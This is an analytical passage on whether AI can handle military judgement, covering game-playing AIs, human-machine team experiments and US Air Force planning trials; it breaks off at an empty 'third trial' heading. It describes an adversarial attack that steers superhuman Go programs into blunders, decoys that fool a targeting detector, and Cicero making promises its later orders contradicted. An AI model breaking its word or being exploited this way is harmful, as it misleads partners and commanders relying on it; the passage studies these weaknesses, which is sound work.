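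Cicero played 40 games anonymously in an online league. It scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. This is good evidence that software can coordinate with people who are also its rivals, but weaker evidence about betrayal. Cicero based its messages on the orders it planned to give, which made it fairly honest. But it recalculated its plan after every message, so its later orders could contradict a promise that had matched its plan when sent.

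*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024) used two dozen games with human players to examine Cicero's communication. It found that Cicero won mainly through tactics and had trouble with persuasion and deception. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy and colleagues, 2025) provided software that lets ordinary language models play the full game without special training. The larger models did best, but the trials compared models with one another, so they do not show how the models would fare against expert Diplomacy players, let alone expert diplomats.

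### What the games supply

Uncertainty, deception and the need to act quickly with a partial view do not by themselves stop machines from performing well, and negotiation is not an absolute barrier. The fact that an enemy hides and bluffs is therefore not enough to show that an officer, rather than a machine, must make a decision.

One possible reason is that the games hide information but never corrupt it. When two Stratego pieces fight, both players see the pieces' true ranks. Poker players who reach the end of a hand show their actual cards. Generals.io displays a scoreboard, which no player can falsify, with the true size of each army and territory. The agent received a long record of these totals to help it infer what the enemy was doing in the fog. No real commander has had intelligence as good as these figures, which arrive every half second and are guaranteed to be correct.

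As in chess, the rules also set the value of each outcome. A Generals.io agent receives +1 for capturing the enemy general and −1 for losing its own, and nobody on its side disputes those values. The programs' discernment, however impressive, concerns only how to reach a goal that somebody else chose.

Games also let an AI practise in a simulator that is fast and can be checked against real play. Straka and colleagues wrote one that can run more than 40 million turns a second on one processor. Their agent's practice games lasted about 730 turns on average, so the simulator could run over 50,000 games' worth of turns each second. They checked it by replaying 10,000 real games, and it matched every square on every turn. Armies have simulators too, some very elaborate, but nobody can check one against 10,000 past wars. Sokota and colleagues limit their own claim to problems for which people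 can build "fast, accurate simulators".

AI can learn some military tasks the way it learns games, by practising in simulation. Engineers can simulate missile interception millions of times, for example. It is much harder to simulate how a village will respond to a patrol, because nobody knows the rules well enough to write them down.

### Games with unstated rules

Not knowing the rules does not necessarily stop a machine either. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small visual games that come with no instructions. The launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains that the player is not told the objective. The player has to try actions, watch what changes on a 64-by-64 grid, work out what counts as success, and plan how to achieve it. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine and extend what earlier ones introduced.

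Scores on this benchmark depend on how efficiently a player finishes each level, not just on how many games it solves. According to *Schema* (2026), which tests another system on the games, the scoring compares the number of actions a player takes with the number taken by people seeing the game for the first time. If a person needed 20 actions for a level and the software needed 40, the software gets the square of one half, or 25%, for that level. Unfinished levels earn nothing, and later levels count for more. A system that finished only the first three of five levels, at half human efficiency, would score 10%.

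When the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.50%, although people could solve every game. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games and manages its memory of them. A model that finished every level with about 26% more actions than the human baseline would get roughly the same score. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. Some of a model's apparent inability to learn rules may therefore come from the software around it.

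Newer results are hard to compare with these. *Schema* and *VISTA* (2026), a system published in October, were both tested on the 25 public games, which developers can study in advance. The foundation keeps 55 other games for tests that it runs itself and another 55 for a competition. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), from November, separates systems that play the hidden competition games on one processor within nine hours from those that play the public games without these limits. The hidden games are more relevant to war, where systems will face situations that their developers couldn't study in advance.

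Finding rules and using them are also separate skills. *DiG-bench* (2026), a similar text-based benchmark, reports only one game that Gemini 3.1 Pro could not beat when given the rules, so most of that model's difficulty lay in finding them. The rapid rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that newer models have become much better at finding rules, so it would be a mistake to base the case for human control on the claim that software can't handle an unfamiliar situation.

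ARC-AGI-3 still differs from war in ways that help the player. A designer chose a goal and built early levels that teach the basic rules one at a time. Once the player has found a rule, it stays true, and no enemy is watching and trying to change it. A mistaken action makes the player somewhat less efficient, whereas an army that crosses a border to see how a neighbour responds may start a war.

### Weak points behind a high average

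In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, at settings that make KataGo superhuman. KataGo lost these games even though Go should be the safest case for a machine, since nothing is hidden, the rules never change, and programs have been far stronger than people since the late 2010s.

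The attacking program played Go poorly, but it had practised against KataGo specifically and steered games into unusual positions in which KataGo made serious blunders. Human experts could learn the method and consistently beat superhuman programs without a computer's help. KataGo's practice against itself had apparently not prepared it for such positions, because a strong player would have had little reason to create them.

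A program's test score may not predict how well it will perform against an enemy who looks for its weaknesses. Suppose a targeting program classifies 98% of vehicles correctly in trials, and nearly all its errors involve one camouflage pattern. That score is a reasonable forecast if the enemy paints its vehicles without considering the program, but the program may fail nearly every time if the enemy discovers the pattern and uses it on every vehicle. Niemeijer's twenty games against Ataraxos were a mild test of such weaknesses, because he had no program trained over millions of moves to beat it.

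Later defences have not solved the problem in Go. Wang and colleagues found that the central weakness survived in versions of KataGo that had trained against their attack. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences, including a different type of network and repeated rounds of attack and retraining. Some stopped known attacks, but none withstood a new attacker trained against the improved program.

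The attack also worked unchanged on other superhuman Go programs, which is evidence that Hill and Blair's cross-checks between AI systems could fail. But a person who knows the attack can recognise it, so a supervisor who had studied it could in principle take over from KataGo at the right moment. Human partners in chess had largely lost the ability to contribute in this way. The supervisor could only help if somebody found the weakness before the enemy used it and there was time to step in.

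### A detector and some decoys

Deception in war can also act on the data before any decision starts. Imagine a drone whose software looks for missile launchers among the vehicles on a road. In testing it flagged 90% of launchers and wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary lorries. Half the vehicles on this road are launchers. When the software flags a vehicle, the probability that it has found a launcher is

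(0.90 × 0.5) / (0.90 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 0.947.

The enemy now fits ordinary lorries with plywood frames and heaters. These decoys raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to 45%. Out of 100 launchers and 100 lorries, the software still flags 90 launchers, but it now flags 45 lorries instead of five. The probability that a flagged vehicle is a launcher is therefore 90/135, or 0.667. The software still displays 0.947 because it uses the false-alarm rate from the tests.

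A commander who considers a wrongful strike nine times as bad as a missed launcher needs a probability above 0.90 that a vehicle is a launcher before striking it. The displayed probability is above that threshold but the true probability is well below it, so even a commander who weighs the two errors sensibly would strike when the true probability is too low. If the commander strikes all 135 flagged vehicles, they would expect about seven wrongful strikes based on the display, but there will be 45.

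A second sensor helps less than one might expect. Suppose it has the same error rates in testing and also flags the vehicle. Software that assumes the two sensors' errors are independent will report a probability of 0.997. Even if the errors are independent, the decoys have reduced the true figure to 0.80. If every decoy that fools one sensor also fools the other, the second sensor adds almost nothing to justify the higher probability on the display.

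The decoys raise the share of vehicles on the road that the software flags from 47.5% to 67.5%, so an alert operator might ask why. But the same increase would occur if the enemy had brought up more launchers, so that they made up about 74% of the traffic. If the software were adjusted to fit this explanation, it would raise its reported probability that a flagged vehicle is a launcher to 0.98. Somebody has to consider that the enemy may be faking the evidence, and then send a patrol or find another source that can tell a launcher from a plywood decoy.

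Better-designed software could do some of this. A poker program treats a large bet as something an opponent might make with a poor hand, and a detector could treat its false-alarm rate as something the enemy chooses. But the rules of poker fix the bets a player can make, while the designer of the detector must guess what the enemy will build, much as Parnas said of missile defence. People also fall for decoys. In Kosovo in 1999, Serbian forces drew NATO air strikes onto dummy tanks. The example is therefore a stronger reason to check the data independently than to replace the software with an officer who looks at the same images.

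### War as politics

Clausewitz would have accepted part of the comparison with games. In *On War*, published in 1832 after his death, he wrote that of all human activities, war most resembles a game of cards, because chance and uncertainty run through it. He thought that most of the information commanders act on is doubtful. The poker program Pluribus, which beat professional players without seeing their cards, is fairly good evidence that AI can handle the kind of chance and uncertainty he described.

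Clausewitz's idea of friction is hard to reproduce in a game. He compared war to the journey of a traveller who expects to arrive in four or five more hours on a good road. At the next stop there are no fresh horses, then the country becomes hilly and night falls, and the traveller is glad to find any bed. Each difficulty is small, but together they ruin the plan. In StarCraft, a tank drives where the player sends it. Nobody misreads an order, runs out of fuel because of a clerk's mistake or refuses to advance. Programmers can add breakdowns and delays to a simulator, but they have to know roughly how often these occur and which ones occur together.

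Clausewitz's best-known claim is that war continues politics by other means. He added that a war's original political aims can change a great deal while it lasts, in response to events and their likely consequences. In the Korean War, for example, the United Nations set out in June 1950 to repel North Korea's invasion of the South. After a successful landing at Inchon in September, the aim grew to include a united Korea, and American troops advanced towards the Chinese border. China then entered the war in force. By the summer of 1951 the two sides were negotiating an armistice close to the original dividing line.

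In October 1950, maximising the territory held by UN forces in Korea would have been the right objective for a planning program, but perhaps only for a month. Leaders also disagreed about the payoffs. General Douglas MacArthur wanted to widen the war to China, but President Harry Truman did not and eventually dismissed him. Britain's prime minister flew to Washington after Truman spoke publicly about using atomic weapons. American public support for the war dropped after China joined it. A programmer would have had no single list of values to copy, and much of the leaders' work was arguing over what those values should be.

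When China entered the Korean War in 1950, it added a new army to a conflict already under way. In Stratego, a third player can't join partway through a game. In war, an enemy who is losing can recruit an ally or wait for the other side's voters to tire of the fighting. Truman also could not replay the autumn of 1950 a thousand times, as an AI can replay a game, to learn how often an advance to the Chinese border would bring China into the war.

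James Johnson makes a similar argument about the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) in *Automating the OODA Loop in the Age of Intelligent Machines* (2022). John Boyd, the American air force officer who devised the loop, considered orienting the most important step, and it depends on a person's experience, culture and ability to revise a mental picture. Johnson argues that people who treat the loop as a cycle to run faster have missed this. Machine learning finds patterns in past data, but strategic situations often have no close precedent. He concludes that AI cannot reliably complement people in understanding a strategic situation, let alone replace them, and that relying on it makes people more important.

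Johnson's conclusion goes further than the evidence now supports. He argues partly from machines' difficulty with novelty and uncertainty, and the results from Stratego and ARC-AGI-3 weaken that part of his case, though neither involves anything like a real strategic decision. His claim that an army cannot confine the effects of automation to tactics is more persuasive. If software speeds up a hundred small engagements along a border, leaders may face a crisis that none of them chose, with less time to think about it.

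Goldfarb and Lindsay draw a more useful distinction between problems of data, which come from uncertainty and friction, and problems of judgement, which come from politics. The games give some reason to expect machines to keep improving at inference from poor data, but no reason to expect them to settle what a war is for, because the objective of every game was set before play began.

### Whether people are better prepared

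People get little practice at war either. A general may command in only one major war in a career, and a president may never have made a decision about war before taking office. Their aims also shift, and they disagree with one another. If the lack of repetition makes software unfit for strategy, it should count against human commanders too. On 15 October 1950, General MacArthur told President Truman that there was very little chance of Chinese intervention in Korea, and within days Chinese troops were crossing the border.

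The argument that strategy is hard to learn applies to humans as well as AI. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, reported on about two decades of forecasts by specialists and found that simple statistical rules often did better. Most of those forecasts did not concern command in war, but the specialists also had to learn from rare events and slow feedback.

Defenders of human command can answer that people draw on experience from other settings. A minister who has never started a war has still seen allies break promises and voters change their minds. This was a strong argument for preferring people to AlphaStar, which was trained only on StarCraft. It is weaker when the alternative is a language model trained on thousands of histories, memoirs and diplomatic papers, although reading about betrayal may not teach the same lessons as experiencing it.

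The reply refutes the claim that people predict better than AI in war because war is unlike a game, but it doesn't address the claim about authority. A program might have forecast China's response better than MacArthur did, but Truman would still have had to decide whether a united Korea was worth the risk.

The two questions need different evidence. To find out whether officers or software predict better, researchers would have to give both the same unfamiliar conflict, corrupt some of the reports, and change the political aim halfway through. None of these games does that, and simulated wars with language models come only somewhat closer.

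## Experiments on people who receive machine advice

A person who reviews a machine's recommendation has to judge whether it is right and, if they disagree with it, how much to trust their own view. Researchers have tested how people do this in hundreds of experiments, a few of them with soldiers and officials. Nearly all of these are surveys and simulations in which a mistake has little consequence for the participant.

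### How well officials judge without a machine

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, measured how well national security officials judge uncertainty on their own. He surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilians from more than forty NATO members and partner countries while they attended courses at four military colleges. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Most of the 63,130 judgements were about present facts, but some were about future events.

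A single estimate is hard to score, because a statement with a 70% chance of being true may still be false. Friedman therefore grouped the estimates by their stated probability. If officials judge uncertainty well, the statements they rate at 90% should be true about 90% of the time. These statements were true only 57% of the time, while those rated at 10% were true 32% of the time. Even when officials claimed complete certainty, they were wrong in more than a quarter of cases.

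He also calculated each official's Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the estimates and the truth, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.250. The average official scored 0.280, and 68% did worse than 0.250. The officials did have some knowledge, since they tended to give higher probabilities to the true statements, but their overconfidence cancelled out its benefit to their scores. An official who says 90% about statements that are true 57% of the time averages about 0.354 on them, and would have scored about 0.245 by saying 57%.

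The way Friedman worded a question also changed the answers. He asked some officials for the chances that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chances that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average estimates should add up to 100%, but across 280 such questions they added up to 110%. If the same bias affects air defence, an officer who asks whether an aircraft is hostile will tend to reach a higher probability that it is hostile than one who asks whether it is friendly.

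This could matter a great deal to the commander who fires only when the probability that an aircraft is hostile is above 0.90. An overconfident officer can mislead that commander by reporting a probability well above the true one, just as a detector fooled by decoys can.

Friedman measured quick intuition, and he acknowledges that officials put less effort into a survey than into a real decision. He cites an earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which found that the analysts were underconfident. Careful procedures may therefore remove much of the bias, though an officer with two minutes to decide can't use them. Friedman's results show that unaided officials are a poor standard of comparison, but they don't show that a machine would do better, because he didn't give his questions to any software.

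### Whether a team beats its better member

People usually hope that human-machine teams will show complementarity, meaning that the team does better than either the human or the machine alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviews 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. It converts 370 comparisons from these experiments to a common scale called Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is medium.

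On average, the teams beat people working alone by 0.64 but did worse than the better of the two partners by 0.23. The first result is useful where the law requires a person to decide, because it shows that software usually helps that person. The second is evidence against adding a person because an armed force expects the pair to be more accurate than the software alone.

The average also combines two opposite results. The team outperformed the people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI at the task, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two experiments that used the same design and an AI with the same 73% accuracy. In the first, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's advice, so they would have done better to accept every answer it gave. In the second,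 people classified pictures of birds and were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. This is probably because people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the AI is wrong.

The type of task mattered too. Teams lost 0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of options, as in target identification. They gained 0.19 when people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, though the estimate is too uncertain to rule out zero effect.

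The same researchers repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using almost entirely different studies, and got much the same result. Teams beat unaided people by 0.53 and fell short of the better partner by 0.35. Newer AI had therefore not solved the problem, at least in the experiments published by journals and conferences by October 2026. Those experiments probably lag behind the best current models, because peer review takes time.

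The estimate of 0.35 also comes from a small part of the evidence. Of the 1,955 comparisons with unaided people, only 171 included a test of the AI alone, so more than nine in ten could not be used to tell whether the person added anything. AI agents searched for studies, read them and extracted the data for the 2026 analysis, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. They warn that the agents may have missed studies or copied numbers wrongly. The results closely match their 2024 results, which is some reassurance.

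"The better of the two" is also a demanding standard for an army. A researcher knows after the experiment which partner was better, but a commander has to choose in advance, and the better partner may change when the enemy adopts a new decoy. A team slightly worse than the better partner alone might be a reasonable choice for a force that doesn't know which partner that will be.

### What kinds of team researchers test

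These averages depend on which arrangements researchers chose to study. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) sorts 54 experiments by how team members worked together. In the largest group (18 experiments), one AI makes a recommendation and one person makes the final decision, usually about how to classify something. An officer who approves or rejects a recommended shot is in roughly this position.

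In the next group, of 11 experiments, each team has at least three members, who do different jobs at the same time. In one, a simulated reconnaissance flight, an AI navigated while one person flew the aircraft and another took photographs. In a third group, of six experiments, one person and one AI work back and forth because neither can finish the task alone.

Most of these experiments don't resemble work in a military headquarters. Hughes and Habli searched for papers up to April 2025 that used the phrase "human-AI team", and found no experiment that combined several people with several AIs, as a staff using many programs at once would. None had a leader outside the team, such as a commander who receives its conclusions without having heard the discussion. Games were the most common application, with 10 papers, and seven papers concerned aviation, the military or space. The search will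 have missed experiments on decision aids that went by other names, but the published averages still mostly describe one person checking one recommendation, and it is risky to apply them to a whole staff.

In the 2024 analysis, people made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, though this may be one of the least promising arrangements. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Those three showed a gain on average, but there were too few to be sure of it. In the 2026 analysis, teams that divided the work did better than other teams when compared with either unaided people or the better partner working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this is only an association, since the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

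### When a human check improves on the machine

Simple arithmetic shows why checking an accurate machine is hard. Let *a* be the probability that the machine is right. Let *x* be the share of its correct answers that the person wrongly overrides, and *y* the share of its errors that the person corrects. The team is right with probability

*a*(1 − *x*) + (1 − *a*)*y*.

The person costs the team *ax* and gains it (1 − *a*)*y*. The team therefore beats the machine only if

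*y*/*x* > *a*/(1 − *a*).

The left-hand side is how many times more likely the person is to overturn a wrong answer than a right one. If the machine is right 90% of the time, this ratio has to exceed 9 for the team to do better than the machine alone. An officer who corrects 30% of the machine's errors and overturns 5% of its right answers has a ratio of 6, and the team is right 88.5% of the time. If the officer overturns only 2% of the right answers, the ratio is 15 and the team is right 91.2% of the time.

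If an upgrade raises the machine's accuracy to 97%, the required ratio rises to about 32. The more careful officer, who still has a ratio of 15, now brings the team's accuracy down to about 96%. The officer's skill is unchanged, but there are fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to spoil. Human partners in chess seem to have lost their advantage in much the same way. In practice, an upgrade would probably also change *x* and *y*, since the remaining errors might be harder for a person to spot, or so absurd that anyone would notice them.

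The experiments with birds and hotel reviews fit this condition. On the birds, the team reached 90% with an AI that was right 73% of the time, so people must have corrected at least 63% of its errors, even if they never overrode a correct answer. On the hotel reviews, the team fell to 69%, so people must have overridden at least 5% of the AI's correct answers, even if they never corrected an error.

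In war, *a* can change very quickly. The lorries disguised as missile launchers in the earlier example cut it from 0.947 to 0.667 for flagged vehicles, which lowers the ratio a human checker needs from about 18 to 2. A check that wasted time in peacetime trials could therefore become valuable once the enemy deploys decoys, as long as the decoys don't also fool the checker. An armed force that removes its checkers because they lowered accuracy in trials would be relying on the enemy to behave as the trials assumed.

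The condition also treats all errors as equally bad, which they rarely are. Suppose a battery's software assesses 1,000 aircraft, half of them hostile, and correctly identifies 90% of each group. It misses 50 bombers and recommends 50 wrongful shots. An officer who can only veto shots stops 15 of the wrongful ones but also 27 shots at bombers. Total errors rise from 100 to 112, so accuracy falls from 90% to 88.8%. But if a wrongful shot is four times as bad as a missed bomber, the total harm falls from the equivalent of 250 missed bombers to 217, so the veto is worth having even though it makes the team less accurate.

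Raising the software's threshold for recommending a shot would also prevent some wrongful shots. That is often the better solution, unless the officer has information that the software lacks, such as a phone call from the airfield about a jet with a broken transponder.

### Aircraft identification by civilians and cadets

Automation bias lowers *y*, because people accept advice they should have rejected. Algorithm aversion raises *x*, because they reject advice that is better than their own view. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) tested for both in a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

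Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own forces or the enemy's, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten aircraft under time limits of seven or ten seconds, and the last five pictures were harder. After answering, participants usually received a recommendation and could change their answer. The recommendation came from either an AI or a human analyst, and the text described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. All of this varied at random, including whether the advice was right.

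Across the whole sample, people changed their answers more often when they read that the adviser was well tested. Automation bias also varied with knowledge of AI in a way that resembled the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. If this pattern holds, a short introduction to AI could make a soldier's judgement worse before further training improves it.

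Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the same experiment in May 2025 on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation in 3.9% of trials, and the civilians in 9.0%. The two groups seemed about equally prone to algorithm aversion, which Kahn and colleagues counted in 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the civilians'.

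A regression in the same paper gives higher rates of automation bias, 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, because it uses only the trials in which the AI's advice was wrong. The 3.9% is 20 cases out of all 516 easier trials in which a cadet received AI advice. The advice was right in about half of those trials, so they could not show automation bias, and leaving them out roughly doubles the rates. The regression also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. The higher rates are more useful to a commander because they estimate how often people follow the AI when it is wrong.

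The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to interpret. If the advice was right in about half the trials, 44.4% of all trials means that cadets "rejected" correct advice nearly nine times out of ten, which is implausibly high for people who got 77% of the practice rounds right. The count seems to include trials in which a cadet's first answer was correct and already matched the AI's advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. The measure is therefore weak evidence that the two groups are equally averse to algorithms.

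The finding on automation bias is more solid, but it may not reflect military training. The cadets were much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right compared with 52% for the civilians, who could have reached about 50% by guessing. A person who can't tell the aircraft apart has more reason to take advice. The difference in automation bias between the groups remained after the regression adjusted for practice scores, although five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

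The civilians also took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because the aircraft task doesn't depend on knowledge of technology and most people still know little about AI. But anyone who used a chatbot between 2022 and 2025 had many chances to see AI make confident mistakes, which could produce the same caution as a West Point education. Surveying a new sample of civilians would be a fairly cheap way to test this.

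The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6% when it wasn't, whereas the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is a sensible habit for an officer, but it couldn't help in this experiment because the advisers described as well tested were wrong as often as the others.

A larger difference from real systems is the accuracy of the advice. When advice is right only half the time, the ratio in the override condition is 1, so a person with any skill at the task can safely ignore most of it. A fielded system might be right 95% of the time, and people tend to check a reliable machine less. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The participants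 also had to commit to an answer before seeing any advice, which may have protected them in a way that isn't available to an officer whose screen already shows "probably hostile".

The experiment covers only errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice. It leaves out errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine didn't alert them. The officer whose software displays only six of forty objects is at risk of an error of omission, which the West Point experiment didn't test. The stakes were also low. Cadets earned a bonus of 0.1% of their course points for completing the survey, and misidentifying an aircraft put no lives at risk.

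### Experiments with serving personnel

Evidence from serving military personnel points more towards aversion. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The experiments tested how a close replica of a military AI targeting system affected decisions about strikes. The abstract, as reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Adding explanations to the system reduced this aversion.

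This experiment resembles real targeting more closely than a quiz about wing tips does, because both the participants and the interface came from a military setting. But reluctance to follow a machine isn't always a mistake. If participants place great weight on avoiding civilian deaths, they should demand stronger evidence before such a strike, whether a person or a machine recommends it. Their reluctance counts as aversion to machines only if they demand more evidence from a machine than from an equally reliable analyst. The experiment also can't show how the same people would behave at the end of a long shift, with a queue of targets and a superior who wants them approved.

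The Australian Army Research Centre reached a compatible conclusion from simulations of decisions about lethal force. Its researchers recorded participants' choices, whereas earlier work on the subject had relied on surveys. They concluded that people working with a decision-support system may sometimes give its data no weight, although most researchers assume that they will take it into account.

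Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, studied what makes senior officers trust a military AI system. In October 2023 he surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, a group from which the armed forces will draw future generals and admirals. In a conjoint experiment, each officer rated nine descriptions of an AI system in a large war. Nine features varied at random across the descriptions, including the system's purpose, precision and autonomy, the casualties it caused or prevented, and who regulated it. This variation let Lushenko estimate how much each feature mattered.

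Precision clearly increased trust, which averaged 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. Officers also trusted AI more for gathering intelligence than for strikes, and more when a human kept some control. International regulation raised their trust as well, which is a little surprising because officers might be expected to resent outside rules. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), an earlier summary by the same author, reports that service members overall questioned the merits of human-machine teaming.

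These preferences seem reasonable, and they count against the idea that officers will defer to any machine. They are weaker evidence about the "strategic-level" decisions that interest Lushenko. The officers read about a new technology that the army uses on the ground, in the air or in space, and did not deliberate about whether to fight or when to stop. They also read how precise the system was and how many people it killed or saved, whereas a real commander has to decide whether to rely on a system before knowing any of that. A person can also say in a survey that they distrust AI and then approve its recommendation when they have ten seconds to choose.

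### Training and interface design

Some overconfidence is easy to reduce. At the start of the survey, Friedman gave a randomly chosen group of officials a short text explaining that earlier participants had been overconfident, with a graph of the results. Officials spent about two minutes reading it. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others, and nearly all of the improvement came from making less certain estimates. Their score was still worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% to everything. Each official took only one survey, so the study couldn't measure how long the effect lasts.

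Less certainty may also have mixed effects on a person checking a machine. An officer who doubts their own view more will probably override fewer correct answers, which lowers *x*, but may also let more errors pass, which lowers *y*. Whether the team improves depends on which falls more. Friedman's training taught people that they were often wrong, but an officer checking a machine also needs to know when the machine is often wrong. The amateur chess players who won in 2005 had learned this about their engines through long practice.

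Explanations are the most popular remedy in interface design, but the evidence on them is inconsistent. In the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence significantly affected team performance. In their 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working without AI, but the researchers report no such association for outperforming whichever of the human or the AI does better alone. The Israeli personnel became more willing to follow a system that explained its recommendations. That is an improvement only if they became more willing to follow correct advice in particular, because explanations could also make wrong advice more persuasive.

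Explanations probably help most when they give the person something to check. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs prompt people to think critically about the output and verify it independently. It also found that explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. For the battery, a label that reads "hostile, 0.95" encourages the officer to agree. If the display also shows that the estimate depends mainly on the missing transponder reply and that the track partially matches a civilian flight plan, the officer knows whom to call, but the display takes longer to read and the officer has only two minutes.

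Designers can also have officers record their own assessment before they see the machine's, as in the aircraft experiments. This makes it harder to approve a label without looking at the track. It would be too slow for a ballistic missile, and officers handling sixty proposals an hour might start entering careless first answers just to reach the recommendation.

An armed force can test whether such measures work by measuring *x* and *y* for its own crews. Waiting for natural errors would take a long time, since a machine that is right 97% of the time makes only 100 errors in about 3,300 decisions. Trainers can instead plant errors in exercises and count how many the crew catches and how many correct answers it rejects. They would have to keep the planted errors rare, or crews would check more carefully than they normally do. The results would also cover only the kinds of error the trainers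 thought to plant, and an enemy will be looking for others.

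## Trials of AI planners against military staff

In most experiments on machine advice, one person accepts or rejects one recommendation. A military staff has a harder job, because several people must turn a commander's aims into a plan, with no known correct answer to check it against. Since April 2025 the US Air Force has tested AI on this work in a series of trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In the best-known result, from the third trial, 97% of the best software's plans were workable, compared with 48% of the plans people made.

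The trials typically last two weeks and take place in unclassified offices in Las Vegas. Developers write software there for air battle managers, the staff who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. The trials follow an Air Force scheme that divides command into 52 kinds of decision, 13 of which belong to battle management. DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* (2025) describes three of these. A battle manager decides whether an object should become a target, then which weapon system suits it, and then what else the operation requires. The three trials of 2025 covered these decisions in that order, one per trial.

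### The first two trials

In the first trial, in April 2025, American and Canadian battle managers had to work out which actions toward an object, from attack to rescue and resupply, were possible, permissible and desirable. They worked through one scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with new software that four companies and an Air Force team had written.

The official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), reports that people using the software made decisions seven times faster. The software alone responded to more than twice as many problems as people alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with about the same error rate. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* mistakenly attributes the doubling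 in responses to people using the software.

Practice may explain some of the sevenfold gain. The staff worked without the software in the first run, so by the second they knew the kind of scenario and had spent days with the developers. If half the crews had started with the software, the Air Force could have separated the software's effect from that of practice.

The second trial, in July 2025, was about choosing the best available weapon system for a target. Six companies and an Air Force team took part. Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force in the group that leads the trials, said the software took about eight seconds to produce ten courses of action, while the operators took about 16 minutes to produce three (The War Zone, *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*).

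The U.S. Department of War's release *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) described the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". Claude was more reserved, saying that its plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". He gave the example of software choosing an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud, which can hide the target from the weapon's sensor. He expected to need a human in the loop for the foreseeable future to catch such errors.

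Both accounts can be true because people also make mistakes, so software can match them without being reliable. One company's recommendations were valid about 70% of the time. Officials estimated that a single fix would have raised this to more than 90%.

The published figures are also hard to reconcile. Cutting 16 minutes to eight seconds would be a 120-fold improvement, but in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the group, described a sixteenfold one. An airman in the same article recalled that the task took about ten minutes without software. Ten plans is roughly three times as many as three, but Ohlund gave a figure of thirtyfold. Officials were probably measuring different things.

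Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems, or about 300 per problem. If 70% of 300 options are valid, 90 are invalid, and no operator has time to check all 300. The software ranked its options, so a commander mainly needs to know how often the top few were valid, but the officials did not give that figure.

### The third trial

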